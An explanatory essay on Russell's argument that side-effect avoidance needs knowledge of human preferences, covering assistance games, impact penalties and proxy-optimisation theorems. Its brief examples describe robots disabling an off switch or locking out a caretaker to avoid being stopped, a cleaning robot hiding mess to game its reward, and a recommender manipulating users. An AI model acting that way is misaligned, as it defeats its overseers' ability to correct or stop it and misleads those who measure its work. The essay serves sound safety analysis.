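# Russell's argument that avoiding side effects requires knowing what humans value

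## Objectives, side effects and assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that avoiding negative side effects requires knowing what humans value. A negative side effect is damage that a machine does while performing a task but that is not part of the task. According to Russell, a machine with an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out, including things people care about, to extreme values. He concludes that a safe machine has to be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people.

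Much of the disagreement over Russell's argument is about which sense of "knowing" it supports. The knowledge claim is that the machine itself must know what people value. Russell's own proposal is closer to the uncertainty claim, that the machine must model human preferences and be uncertain about them. The information claim is much weaker. It holds that some information about human preferences must enter somewhere, perhaps only through the designer's choices. A rival method, the impact penalty, provides a test case. It lowers a machine's score for changing the world relative to some baseline state, whether or not anyone minds the change. If an impact penalty works, that casts doubt on the knowledge and uncertainty claims.

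### Agents, states and objectives

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. As Russell notes in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the word includes thermostats and corporations and does not imply acting on anyone's behalf.

Suppose a robot carries parcels between two wings of a building with a courtyard in the middle. A state describes the world at one moment by assigning values to a set of variables: the robot's location, the parcel's location, the battery's charge, whether the courtyard gate is open, and the condition of the flower bed. The robot's actions change some of these values.

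An objective is a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, and a machine maximises it by choosing the actions that lead to the highest number. Suppose the designers give the robot 100 points for delivering a parcel and subtract one point per second. The corridor route takes 40 seconds and scores 60. The courtyard route, which goes straight across the flower bed, takes 25 seconds and scores 75. If there is a one in ten chance that soft soil delays the robot by another minute, the robot weights each outcome by its probability, and the courtyard route averages 69, which is still higher than the corridor's 60. This average is the expected value, and "maximise" nearly always means "maximise the expected value".

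Researchers also call objectives reward functions or utility functions. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell distinguishes the two. A reward is the immediate score for one step, while the utility of a state accounts for everything likely to follow from it. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then between −192 and +192, while the utility of a mid-game position depends on all the dice rolls still to come. The difference rarely matters for the argument about side effects, so "objective" can refer to either.

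### The standard model

The designers chose the 100 points and the one point per second, and the robot pursued the objective they had set. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls this division of labour the standard model: "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." The term covers different techniques, including a route planner with a cost function and a destination, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI, in control theorists who minimise a cost function and statisticians who minimise an expected loss.

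Russell argues that AI researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits people and wrongly applied it to machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and they are entitled to have objectives of their own. A machine has only the objective it was given, and if that objective is wrong, a more capable machine is more dangerous. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point in 1960, when he warned that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

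In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his own proposal. The model is sound when people can completely and correctly write down everything that matters within the machine's reach, which is possible for backgammon but probably not for a courtyard with flowers in it.

The model also assumes that the finished machine pursues the objective people wrote down. Rohin Shah, in a mostly sympathetic newsletter summary of the book, doubts that this holds for systems produced by learning. Researchers call this possible mismatch the inner alignment problem, and a perfect objective would not by itself solve it. Russell's argument about side effects concerns what goes wrong even when a machine does maximise the objective it was given.

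### What the objective leaves out

The delivery robot's score depends only on the parcel and the clock. The flower bed is therefore an omitted variable, a feature of the world that the machine can affect but its objective leaves out. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces Russell's general statement, which concerns a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. The argument depends mostly on his premise about what tends to happen to the other variables. A points-per-parcel score is also a proxy objective, a simplified stand-in for everything the people in the building care about.

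A side effect is a change the machine causes that is not part of its task. A robot might leave wheel tracks through a flower bed, or it might free a gate that has been stuck for years. Both are side effects, but people would welcome the second. A side effect is negative only if people mind it, which depends on what they value rather than on the change itself.

A robot can harm something its objective omits because it is indifferent to it. The delivery robot gains nothing from crushing the flowers, which are on the fast route. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the usual example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. It will probably knock the vase over, because going straight through is the most effective way to move the box and the vase doesn't affect its reward. They add that even a tiny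 advantage for the task is enough. If the corridor in the delivery example took 32 seconds, it would score 68 against the courtyard's 69, and the robot would crush the flowers to gain one point.

Other harms help the robot achieve its goal. Suppose the caretaker sometimes stops the robot when he catches it among the flowers, and the robot locks the gate to keep him out. The objective omits his access to the courtyard, just as it omits the flowers, but here the robot gains from the damage itself. In Russell's example, a robot's sole objective is to fetch coffee, and somebody may switch it off on the way. Since, in his words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", the objective gives the robot a reason to disable its off switch. A small model called the off-switch game is meant to remove that reason by making the robot uncertain about what people want.

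Whether harm served a robot's goal or came from indifference depends on whether the robot would expect a lower score if the rest of its plan went ahead without the harm. A robot that drives over a flower bed would score the same if its wheels left no mark, so the damage came from indifference. A robot that locks out its caretaker would expect a lower score if the caretaker got through the gate anyway, so the harm served its goal. The difference affects the remedy, because an indifferent machine does no damage once a harmless route is equally good, whereas a machine that benefits from the damage will seek opportunities to cause it.

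Russell's possible real-world example of a side effect that serves the goal is the algorithm that picks what people see on social media. Its designers reward it for clicks. People with extreme views are easier to predict, he argues, so the algorithm learns to shift its users' opinions, which its objective never mentions. This could happen, but how much of it has happened is less certain. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The chapter's milder claim, that the effect may be contributing to polarization, is safer.

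A bad objective can also lead to reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues treat as a separate problem from side effects. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess might cover the mess with a sheet, exploiting a loophole in a variable that its objective does mention.

### Three principles

*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles. One is that the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of complete futures, including gambles between them. Such a ranking leaves nothing out, so it already covers the flower bed, but nobody can write it down.

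Russell's principle about the machine's starting point is therefore that "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Under this preference uncertainty, the machine holds a probability distribution over what people might want, much as a navigation system holds one over its own position. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* has an earlier wording of the principles that uses "values" where the book uses "preferences", but the change doesn't affect the argument.

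Russell's remaining principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." He reads "behavior" very broadly, to include commands, requests, inaction, the objects people make and their social institutions. He acknowledges that behaviour is a poor guide if taken at face value. A chess player who loses made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player had wanted to lose. To learn preferences from behaviour, the machine needs a model of how people fail to act on them, and Shah thinks that getting such a model completely right "sounds extremely hard". He adds that it may not have to be completely right, provided people can still correct the machine.

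### Assistance games

An assistance game puts the three principles into mathematical form. A person and a robot share a single payoff function, which in the basic version only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) introduced the model under that name, or CIRL for short. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out which reward function someone is maximising from what they do, and in the cooperative version the person can help.

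The parameter θ fixes the person's preferences. Chance draws an initial state and a value of θ from a prior distribution that both the person and the robot know, but only the person sees θ. At each step both players observe the current state, choose their actions and see what the other chose. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and θ, and the game moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later ones discounted. The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward measures how well it does. Its choices can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, so it can learn about θ only from the person's actions.

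The robot and the person share a payoff, but the robot doesn't take on the person's desires. Someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The shared function rewards states in which the person drinks it.

The office-supplies example shows how a robot can update its estimate of what a person values. The two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Each moves once. The person goes first and can make two items in any mixture, then the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by treating every θ as equally likely. Its average estimate is ½, so it values 90 paperclips at 45 and the even split at 50. Then it sees the person make two paperclips. If people simply make whatever they value more, θ must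 be above ½, and the robot's average estimate rises to ¾. It now values 90 paperclips at 67.5, more than the even split's 50, so it makes paperclips.

That is a mistake if θ is 0.52. The person gets 1.04 from the two paperclips and 46.8 from the robot's ninety, a total of 47.84. If the person had made one of each and the robot had understood this as a sign of near-indifference, the total would have been 51. The person gives up 0.04 to teach the robot and gains more than 3 in return. The person therefore does better by acting differently when the robot is watching, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could prove that behaving as a solitary expert is not, in general, the person's best strategy. They also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot needs to carry forward only that probability distribution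 from the past.

In the same example, a robot that never sees the person move makes 50 of each, just as it would if it were sure that θ was ½. Russell concedes that uncertainty that no evidence can reduce averages out, leaving an ordinary machine with a definite objective. His approach differs from the standard model because the machine receives information about preferences while it is running. Orders are part of that information. In slides from a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell treats "fetch some coffee" as evidence that coffee is worth more to the speaker than the robot would otherwise have expected, other things being equal.

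Later work relaxes the assumption that the robot serves one person who knows exactly what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019), the person learns their own rewards by trial and error, while the robot sees their choices but not the payoffs. The paper found that a person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020), the robot serves several people, who may then have reason to mislead it about what they want.

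Assistance games are hard to solve. The test environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the hidden parameters, too many to check one at a time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, studies a repeated version in which the person's preference may change from round to round and the assistant does see the reward after each one. In the long run, its algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee assumes that the person follows the algorithm written for the human side of the game, which few people will do in practice.

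## Russell's argument, premise by premise

Russell's shortest statement of the argument dates from 2014, when the website Edge invited scientists to comment on *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier compared fears of AI to a religion. He thought the real danger lay in actuators, the physical devices that do the damage. If cheap drones start killing people at random, he argued, it makes little difference whether an algorithm or teenagers direct them.

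In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) worried about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, and also dismissed concerns about evil intent and spontaneous consciousness. The quality of a decision here means the expected value of a utility function, presumably written by a human designer. That function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. A capable enough machine will also protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with its task.

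Russell next considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. In a sentence that other writers quote, he says the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result "may be highly undesirable". For the delivery robot in the courtyard, n is at least six: the robot's location, the parcel's location, the battery, the gate, the flower bed and the clock. The score depends only on the parcel's location and the clock, so k is two.

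Russell hedged with "often" and "may", and admitted he had not proved that AI would end the world. He thought a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough. That is a reasonable standard for a warning, but a claim about what every safe machine must be like needs more support. His reply also bears on Lanier's point about actuators, since a decision maker connected through the Internet to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure already has plenty of actuators.

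Russell's remedy in 2014 was to change the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The comment does not mention uncertainty about those values, an idea that became central to his later proposal.

### Midas and the oceans

Russell's favourite comparison is to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. According to Rohin Shah, *Human Compatible* calls the general difficulty of putting the right objective into a machine the "King Midas problem".

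Midas only partly matches the sentence about n variables. His food was among the things he touched, so golden food was part of what he asked for, and he could have caught the mistake by reading his wish carefully. The oceans example in the BBC article *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* is a closer match and harder to fix. Russell imagines a future UN climate summit, COP36, asking an AI system for help with the acidification of the oceans. The people asking already know that narrow objectives are dangerous and have allowed for this, but the system finds a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

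The delegates were careful, but they had no particular reason to think about oxygen, because nobody had that reaction in mind when they wrote the objective. To rule it out by name, they would have had to foresee the solution, and they were asking the machine because they couldn't. This is a good argument against listing harms one at a time, but a weaker one against a general instruction such as "change as little as possible apart from the acidity", which would cover oxygen without naming it. The example is also hypothetical, and some reviewers doubt that a system able to find the reaction would fail to realise that people need to breathe.

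Less dramatic omissions do happen. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people on the street will say they want an autonomous car to avoid collisions. But very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Asking only for collision avoidance leaves out passengers' comfort and the effect on other drivers.

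### The argument in steps

Put together from Russell's texts, the argument against fixed objectives has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine's objective depends on only some of the variables that the machine can affect.
2. A strong optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.
3. People care about some of the remaining variables.
4. Designers cannot list everything that people care about.
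5. So a capable machine with a fixed objective will often do harm.

A further step leads from there to Russell's own design:

6. Only a machine that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to leave the remaining variables alone, or to ask about them.
7. So a safe machine must be uncertain about human preferences.

Hardly anyone would dispute that real objectives leave things out, or that people care about some of those things. Russell's claim that optimisation will often push the omitted variables to extreme values is more open to question. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls it "not immediately obvious". According to the post, the claim is likely to hold when maximising the objective forces its variables to unusual values, but doubtful when they only have to reach ordinary, plausible ones. Later theorems give conditions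 under which the claim holds.

Even if the machine does push variables to extremes, they may not be the ones people care about. Suppose an objective omits 40 variables, people care about 5 of them, and the machine pushes 10 to an extreme. If the machine's choice of variables has nothing to do with what people care about, it has about a 78 per cent chance of pushing at least one of the five and doing some harm. The chance could be lower in practice, because designers probably put the most important things into the objective, so what they leave out should matter less than average. But people also care about land, energy and money, which a machine can use for almost any task, so it is more likely to interfere with those than with a variable picked at random.

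Without the premise that designers cannot list everything people value, the argument would only show that they should write longer objectives. Russell's reason for the premise is that people know their preferences in a way they may not be able to put into words. In a footnote to *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he says that a person "knows" their reward function only in the sense of acting as if they knew it. English speakers know the difference between "cat" and "cut" in the same way, without being able to write down the acoustic rule. So designers may be unable to write down what people value even though people constantly reveal it in what they do, which is why Russell wants machines to learn from behaviour.

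*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* drops the sentence about n variables and relies mostly on this premise. Russell writes that, outside artificial settings, we have very little chance of specifying our objectives so completely and correctly that more capable machines pursuing them are guaranteed to produce good outcomes. A guarantee is a high standard, and a rough objective might work well enough in a machine that can't affect very much, even though nobody could prove that it always will.

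The harm a fixed objective does also depends on whether people can undo it in time. Russell jokes in *If We Succeed* that when a genie grants us three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. If the caretaker can stop the delivery robot and replant the flowers, the incomplete objective is a nuisance. Russell expects that a sufficiently capable machine would prevent such corrections, taking pre-emptive steps to make sure it achieved its objective, including defending itself against interference. With that assumption, the conclusion about fixed objectives is plausible for very capable machines and much less so for weak ones.

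### From harmful objectives to uncertain machines

Someone could accept every premise up to the conclusion that fixed objectives do harm and still not build a machine that is uncertain about what humans value. They might instead keep their machines weak, give them very little to affect, or look for a better fixed objective that discourages damage in general.

In the chapter, Russell sets aside the unlikely case in which the standard model is sound. He then writes that if people can't specify their objectives completely, the machine "will necessarily be uncertain as to our objectives" but must still pursue them for us.

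This inference depends on the machine being obliged to satisfy everything a person wants. Russell thinks that a more sensible definition of AI "would have machines pursuing our objectives", and he means all of them. Without a full description of those objectives, a machine is bound to be ignorant of some of them. But the owner of a delivery robot may only want it to deliver parcels and not break anything. A robot with that narrower job may not need any view about what its owner wants from life.

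Lacking information about human preferences is also different from having a probability distribution over them. A thermostat has no information about human preferences, and nothing in it represents that lack. Russell's claim that machines will necessarily be uncertain describes the information they lack. His principle that the machine is initially uncertain is a design requirement, which designers could ignore by giving the machine a single confident guess about what humans prefer.

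The claim that *only* an uncertain machine has a reason to be careful therefore needs its own argument, and there is a simple apparent counterexample. The delivery robot expects 69 points from the courtyard route and 60 from the corridor. Suppose the designers subtract 10 points whenever the robot leaves the ground different from how it found it. The courtyard is now worth 59 points, so the robot takes the corridor. It has a reason to spare the flower bed, even though its objective is fixed and it has no beliefs about what anybody wants. Such penalties may fail in more capable machines or messier environments, and research on impact penalties is largely about whether they do. To argue from the danger of harmful objectives to the need for uncertain machines, Russell needs a premise that rules out these penalties and every other remedy except uncertainty.

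*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* considers several simpler remedies and rejects them. Letting the machine choose its own objectives doesn't help, because the criteria for choosing would be objectives too. Nor can people count on more intelligent machines being more altruistic, since there is little evidence that intelligence works that way even in humans. Forming human-machine teams doesn't solve the problem either, because a team needs shared values to begin with. Russell also considers proposals, discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to seal a machine off and only let it answer questions. He replies that nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans, let alone one that would hold a superintelligent machine.

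Russell's list does not include limiting how much a machine changes the world. The nearest item is "provably enforceable restrictions on behavior", which he compares to writing loophole-free tax law for superintelligent tax evaders. It isn't clear that this comparison applies to a penalty for changing the world. Tax evaders look for loopholes because they want to keep money that the law would take. A penalty is part of what the machine maximises, so the machine isn't working against it as an evader works against the law.

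Russell could answer that the penalty has loopholes too, because designers have to decide which changes it counts. If it counts marks on the ground but not noise, then noise is an omitted variable, and his original argument applies to the new objective as well. This is probably the best argument for his missing premise, but it wouldn't apply to a penalty that somehow counted every change. Russell would also have to show that no such penalty can work, and he doesn't do that in his list of rejected remedies.

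### Knowing, being uncertain and being informed

Russell warns in the same essay that a single badly designed household robot would put the whole industry out of business if it cooked the family's cat because it failed to realise that the cat was worth more to them as a pet than as a meal. This example helps separate the three claims about what safety requires.

According to the knowledge claim, the cat is safe only if the robot knows that the family loves it. The uncertainty claim allows the robot not to know this, as long as it is uncertain how much the family values the cat. A robot that thinks the cat might be precious has a reason to ask before cooking it, or to cook something else. The information claim doesn't require the robot to have any beliefs about the cat. Designers who know that people love their pets could protect the cat by building a robot that only cooks what it finds in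 the fridge.

Some of Russell's wording, such as the cat sentence, sounds like the knowledge claim. The strongest example is in another piece for Edge, where he writes that robots in the home, like self-driving cars, must "share a good deal of the human value system". But the same piece also describes how a machine should behave before it has learned that system. He expects a machine designed to be risk-averse, with very broad prior beliefs about what people might value, to talk with us at length and explore our literature and history before it takes any serious action. If a machine already had to know our values to be safe, it could not safely start that conversation.

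Later texts are clearer. In the chapter, Russell says that a robot in an assistance game will generally behave in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing attributes of the world whose value is unknown. He credits this result to Shah and colleagues, and adds that even a robot that "knows nothing at all about human preferences" will still take actions that widen the person's options. *If We Succeed* repeats both statements. If both are right, the claim that avoiding side effects requires knowing what humans value is false, because a robot can avoid damaging something without knowing what it is worth.

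BBC Radio 4's *AI*, which summarises a lecture by Russell, gives his main principle as the idea that machines should know that they don't know people's true objectives. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports his reply to a writer who doubted that there is any universal morality to build in. Russell said that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single set of human values into a machine. He pointed to a passage in *Human Compatible* that describes the idea of doing so as the most common misunderstanding of his proposal.

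How strongly Russell makes the uncertainty claim depends on the problem he is discussing. He calls uncertainty necessary mainly when he discusses control. On slides about the off switch, he says that the robot "must allow for uncertainty about the true human objective". *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, calls uncertainty about the objective "essential for ensuring that we can switch the machine off". The chapter makes the broadest statement, that uncertainty is "crucial to building AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans".

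That sentence is narrower than it looks. "Arbitrary intelligence" excludes ordinary robots, and "provably" excludes safe machines whose safety no one can prove. "Beneficial" also means more than harmless or free of side effects. In *Human Compatible*, a machine is beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives, so a machine that does one small job and damages nothing would hardly count.

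Russell's only claim about side effects themselves is that an uncertain robot will generally be careful. This makes uncertainty one way to get careful behaviour, but leaves open whether there are others.

Even the positive statement needs some support, because uncertainty alone doesn't always make a machine careful. Russell concedes that when a machine can't learn anything more, it can replace its uncertainty with an average and act on that. In the Edge piece, he adds aversion to risk. The chapter relies instead on the robot being able to learn more from people, so the robot holds back partly because more evidence may come.

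The claim that avoiding side effects "requires knowing what humans value" therefore fairly describes Russell's position only if "knowing" includes having a probability distribution over what people might value and a way to improve it.

### What depends on the uncertainty claim

The uncertainty claim has to be about machines whose reach is too large for engineers to think of nearly everything that might go wrong. Taken literally, it implies that no machine can act safely in the world without a model of people, but a dishwasher has no such model and is reasonably safe because its reach is so small. Russell's exception for the standard model covers such cases.

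If Russell is right, researchers could improve impact penalties for years and still have none they could trust in a very capable machine. Safety would depend on inferring what people want from their behavior, despite their mistakes and changes of mind. Russell is fairly optimistic about this in his second Edge piece, citing the enormous record of human actions and our attitudes to them, and the commercial incentives for getting it right. He also doubts that learning human values is intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. But he admits that nobody yet understands how much the damage from small errors about values might grow as decision-making improves.

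If the information claim alone is true, designers have more choice. They still need to know something about what people mind, since somebody has to decide that marks on the ground count and tyre wear doesn't. But they could put that knowledge into a penalty or a restriction, and a warehouse robot, for example, could then be safe without representing anyone's preferences.

The difference could also affect the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell hopes that researchers will agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, which would give policymakers some guidance on regulation. If those templates required uncertainty about human preferences and the uncertainty claim were false, regulators would forbid some safe machines. If the claim were true and the templates didn't require that uncertainty, regulators would approve machines that stayed careful only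 until they became more capable.

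## When an omitted variable is pushed to an extreme

Russell's premise is that a strong optimiser will often push the variables its objective omits to extreme values. Suppose, for example, that a robot's objective is its speed, x, and omits its care, y, meaning how closely it watches for people and furniture. Both draw on one processor with ten units of computing power, so x + y may not exceed 10, and neither can go below 0. The robot does best with x = 10 and y = 0. It takes no care, even though the objective doesn't penalise care, because each unit of care would reduce its speed by one unit.

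If the robot had a second processor, speed and care could each go up to 10 independently. The top score would be 10 whether y was 0, 4 or 10, so maximizing the score would not push y to an extreme. It would not protect y either, because the score would stay the same if a software fault switched the cameras off. But a variable that the machine has no reason to change will usually stay roughly where it was.

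The limit also has to be tight for care to be pushed to an extreme. If speed and care share the ten units but the motors top out at a speed of 6, the robot has four units to spare, and any level of care y from 0 to 4 gives the same score. Maximizing speed can also push care up. If the robot falls over whenever its speed exceeds its care, its best plan is to raise both to 10, which is an extreme that people welcome. Russell's sentence covers this case too, since he didn't say which extreme.

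*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the sentence and cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming to argue that the outcome is even certain in some cases. These are cases where the objective is linear (each unit of a variable adds a fixed amount) and the possible states form a convex polygon (a flat-sided region with no dents). The page adds that many real problems are similar enough for the result to carry over in practice.

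"Certain" is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one corner of such a region is a best state, and other states may tie with it. With two processors, the possible states form a square, and every point along its right-hand side is equally good for the robot, including x = 10, y = 5. A corner also doesn't have to be an extreme for every variable. Suppose the robot needs exactly 4 units of care at top speed, because it falls over with less and slows down with more, but can have any amount from 0 to 10 at a standstill. The possible states then form a triangle whose fastest corner has y = 4, which is not an extreme of y.

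### A model with one limit for everything

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) builds the shared limit into a general model. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and people always prefer more of each. Something like room temperature, where people want a middling value, would have to be represented as "closeness to 20 degrees". A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

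People give the robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The robot then changes the world step by step. The model treats the robot as a black box, assuming only that every state along the way is possible and that the robot's proxy score converges to the highest possible value. For the robot with one processor, L is 2, J is 1, the cost function is x + y − 10, and both floors are 0.

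The model lists only attributes that people care about, so it assumes that every omitted attribute matters to them. It can describe what happens to those attributes, but not how often a machine's omissions matter.

Theorem 1 states that if the robot's changes converge to some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the robot had settled at a speed of 7 with a care of 3. It could cut care by half a unit and use the freed computing power to raise its speed to 7.5, so it hadn't settled. The same argument works for any number of attributes, because the cost rises continuously with each of them, so cutting any omitted attribute that is above its floor lets the robot raise a mentioned one.

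This is a stronger version of Russell's premise, with "always" in place of "often". Most of that strength comes from the single limit, which means that every further cut in any omitted attribute gains the machine something, however deep the earlier cuts were. But once the delivery robot in the courtyard has flattened a strip of the flower bed, digging up the rest wouldn't deliver the parcel any sooner, so the flowers are damaged but not reduced to their minimum. Theorem 1 fits attributes that compete for something a machine can easily convert to other uses, like money, land, energy or people's attention. It fits much less well when the damage comes from a single event on the way to the goal.

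Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum also isn't necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". If people value each unit of speed at 2 and each unit of care at 1, they too want all ten units to go into speed. The model needs an assumption about what people value before we can conclude that an extreme is harmful.

### Compactness and diminishing returns

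Theorem 2 supplies that assumption. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the limit (ignoring the floors for now) and are worth at least u to people is compact. This means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend infinitely in any direction. If you change the world far enough in any direction, the result either violates the limit or is worth less than u.

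The theorem has two directions. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings people to or below any given level of value, however low, provided the floor of one omitted attribute is low enough. When the condition fails, this is untrue of at least one incomplete proxy.

Suppose people would accept any state worth at least u to them. Compactness guarantees that one of these acceptable states gives the robot the highest score among them. Starting from that state, slightly cutting an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one would increase the score, so the new state can't be acceptable. The robot's highest possible score is therefore above that of any acceptable state, and a robot that gets close enough to it must be in an unacceptable state. The proof only requires u to be low enough to allow that cut.

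Suppose the same people, who value speed at 2 and care at 1, face floors far below zero, so that negative care means actively driving at things. Every trade of care for speed now helps them. At a speed of 10 and a care of 0 the value is 20, and at a speed of 1,010 and a care of −1,000 it is 1,020. The set of states worth at least 20 is unbounded, so it isn't compact, and a robot that maximises speed serves these people perfectly. A robot whose objective mentions only care would serve them terribly, since a care of 1,010 and a speed of −1,000 is worth −990. So when compactness fails, some incomplete objectives are harmless, but the designers may have picked a harmful one.

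Proposition 1 gives a more familiar condition that is sufficient for compactness. For each attribute, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a sensitivity, which is the value people get from a little more of it divided by how much of the limit that increase uses up. The proposition requires diminishing returns, meaning that sensitivity never rises, and falls towards zero, as the attribute grows. For example, going from a standstill to walking pace is worth a lot, while going from fast to very fast is worth little or uses up much of the limit. The proposition also requires each attribute to contribute separately to both value and use of the limit, and each extra unit to use up at least some minimum amount of the limit.

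Suppose people value the two qualities at √x + √y. An even split of the ten units is worth 4.47 to them, and a robot with all ten units in speed is worth 3.16. Diminishing returns seem reasonable for most things people want. But someone who thinks the billionth happy life adds as much as the first would not accept diminishing returns for the number of happy lives, unless each extra life also took more resources to bring about.

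### Four attributes of a recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

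The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Say it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with floors at 0. The squares add up to exactly 100 and the value is 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement evenly and cuts the other two evenly to make room, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the proxy | Value to people |
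|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

For a good part of the run, the incomplete objective benefits people. Value rises to 20, the highest the limit allows, because of the sensitivities. Under a limit on squares, each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit the larger the attribute already is, so at the start a little more revenue yields seven times as much value per unit of the limit as a little more diversity. The objective happens to include exactly the two attributes that people are short of. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point the system takes from the attributes people are now short of.

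Most of the harm comes very late. Raising the proxy score by one per cent, from 14 to 14.14, reduces the value people get by 1.86, nearly half of what they had gained at the peak. A designer who watched only the score would see steady progress throughout.

In this example, it doesn't matter much which two attributes the designers choose. Every pair ends at 14.1, below the 16 people started with, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots also end in a loss for every pair. The number of attributes matters more. An objective that includes only revenue ends at 10, while one that includes three of the four attributes ends at 17.3, above the starting value, even though the omitted attribute falls to zero.

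These numbers don't describe any actual platform. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the sum and the squares for illustration. They cite an earlier paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote for their claim that engagement metrics contribute to clickbait and polarization. The example shows that, under ordinary assumptions, a proxy can look right for a long time and then go wrong quickly.

### How low the floors go

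The recommender ends at 14.1, which is worse than 16 but not catastrophic. Theorem 2 is about arbitrarily large losses, which require much lower floors. Lower floors alone wouldn't be enough here, because the limit counts squares. A diversity of −3 uses up as much of the limit as a diversity of 3, so the system gains nothing by going below zero. For the loss to grow without bound, further cuts must also keep freeing up room under the limit.

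*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which the omitted variable is pushed to an extreme. People care about the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With a floor of 0 for beauty, a machine that maximises happiness alone reaches a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0. If the floor is lowered to −1,000, the machine cuts beauty all the way down to it, because each cut allows slightly more happiness. Happiness rises only to about 4.32, while the total value falls to about −996.

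Neth keeps the floor at 0 and uses the same example to question compactness. Suppose the machine starts at (2, 2), where the value is 4. It ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at its floor of 0, so people are slightly better off even though the condition holds. In his words, "The lower bound rescues us." Theorem 2 shows that optimisation would be bad if a floor were low enough, but it doesn't show whether actual floors are that low.

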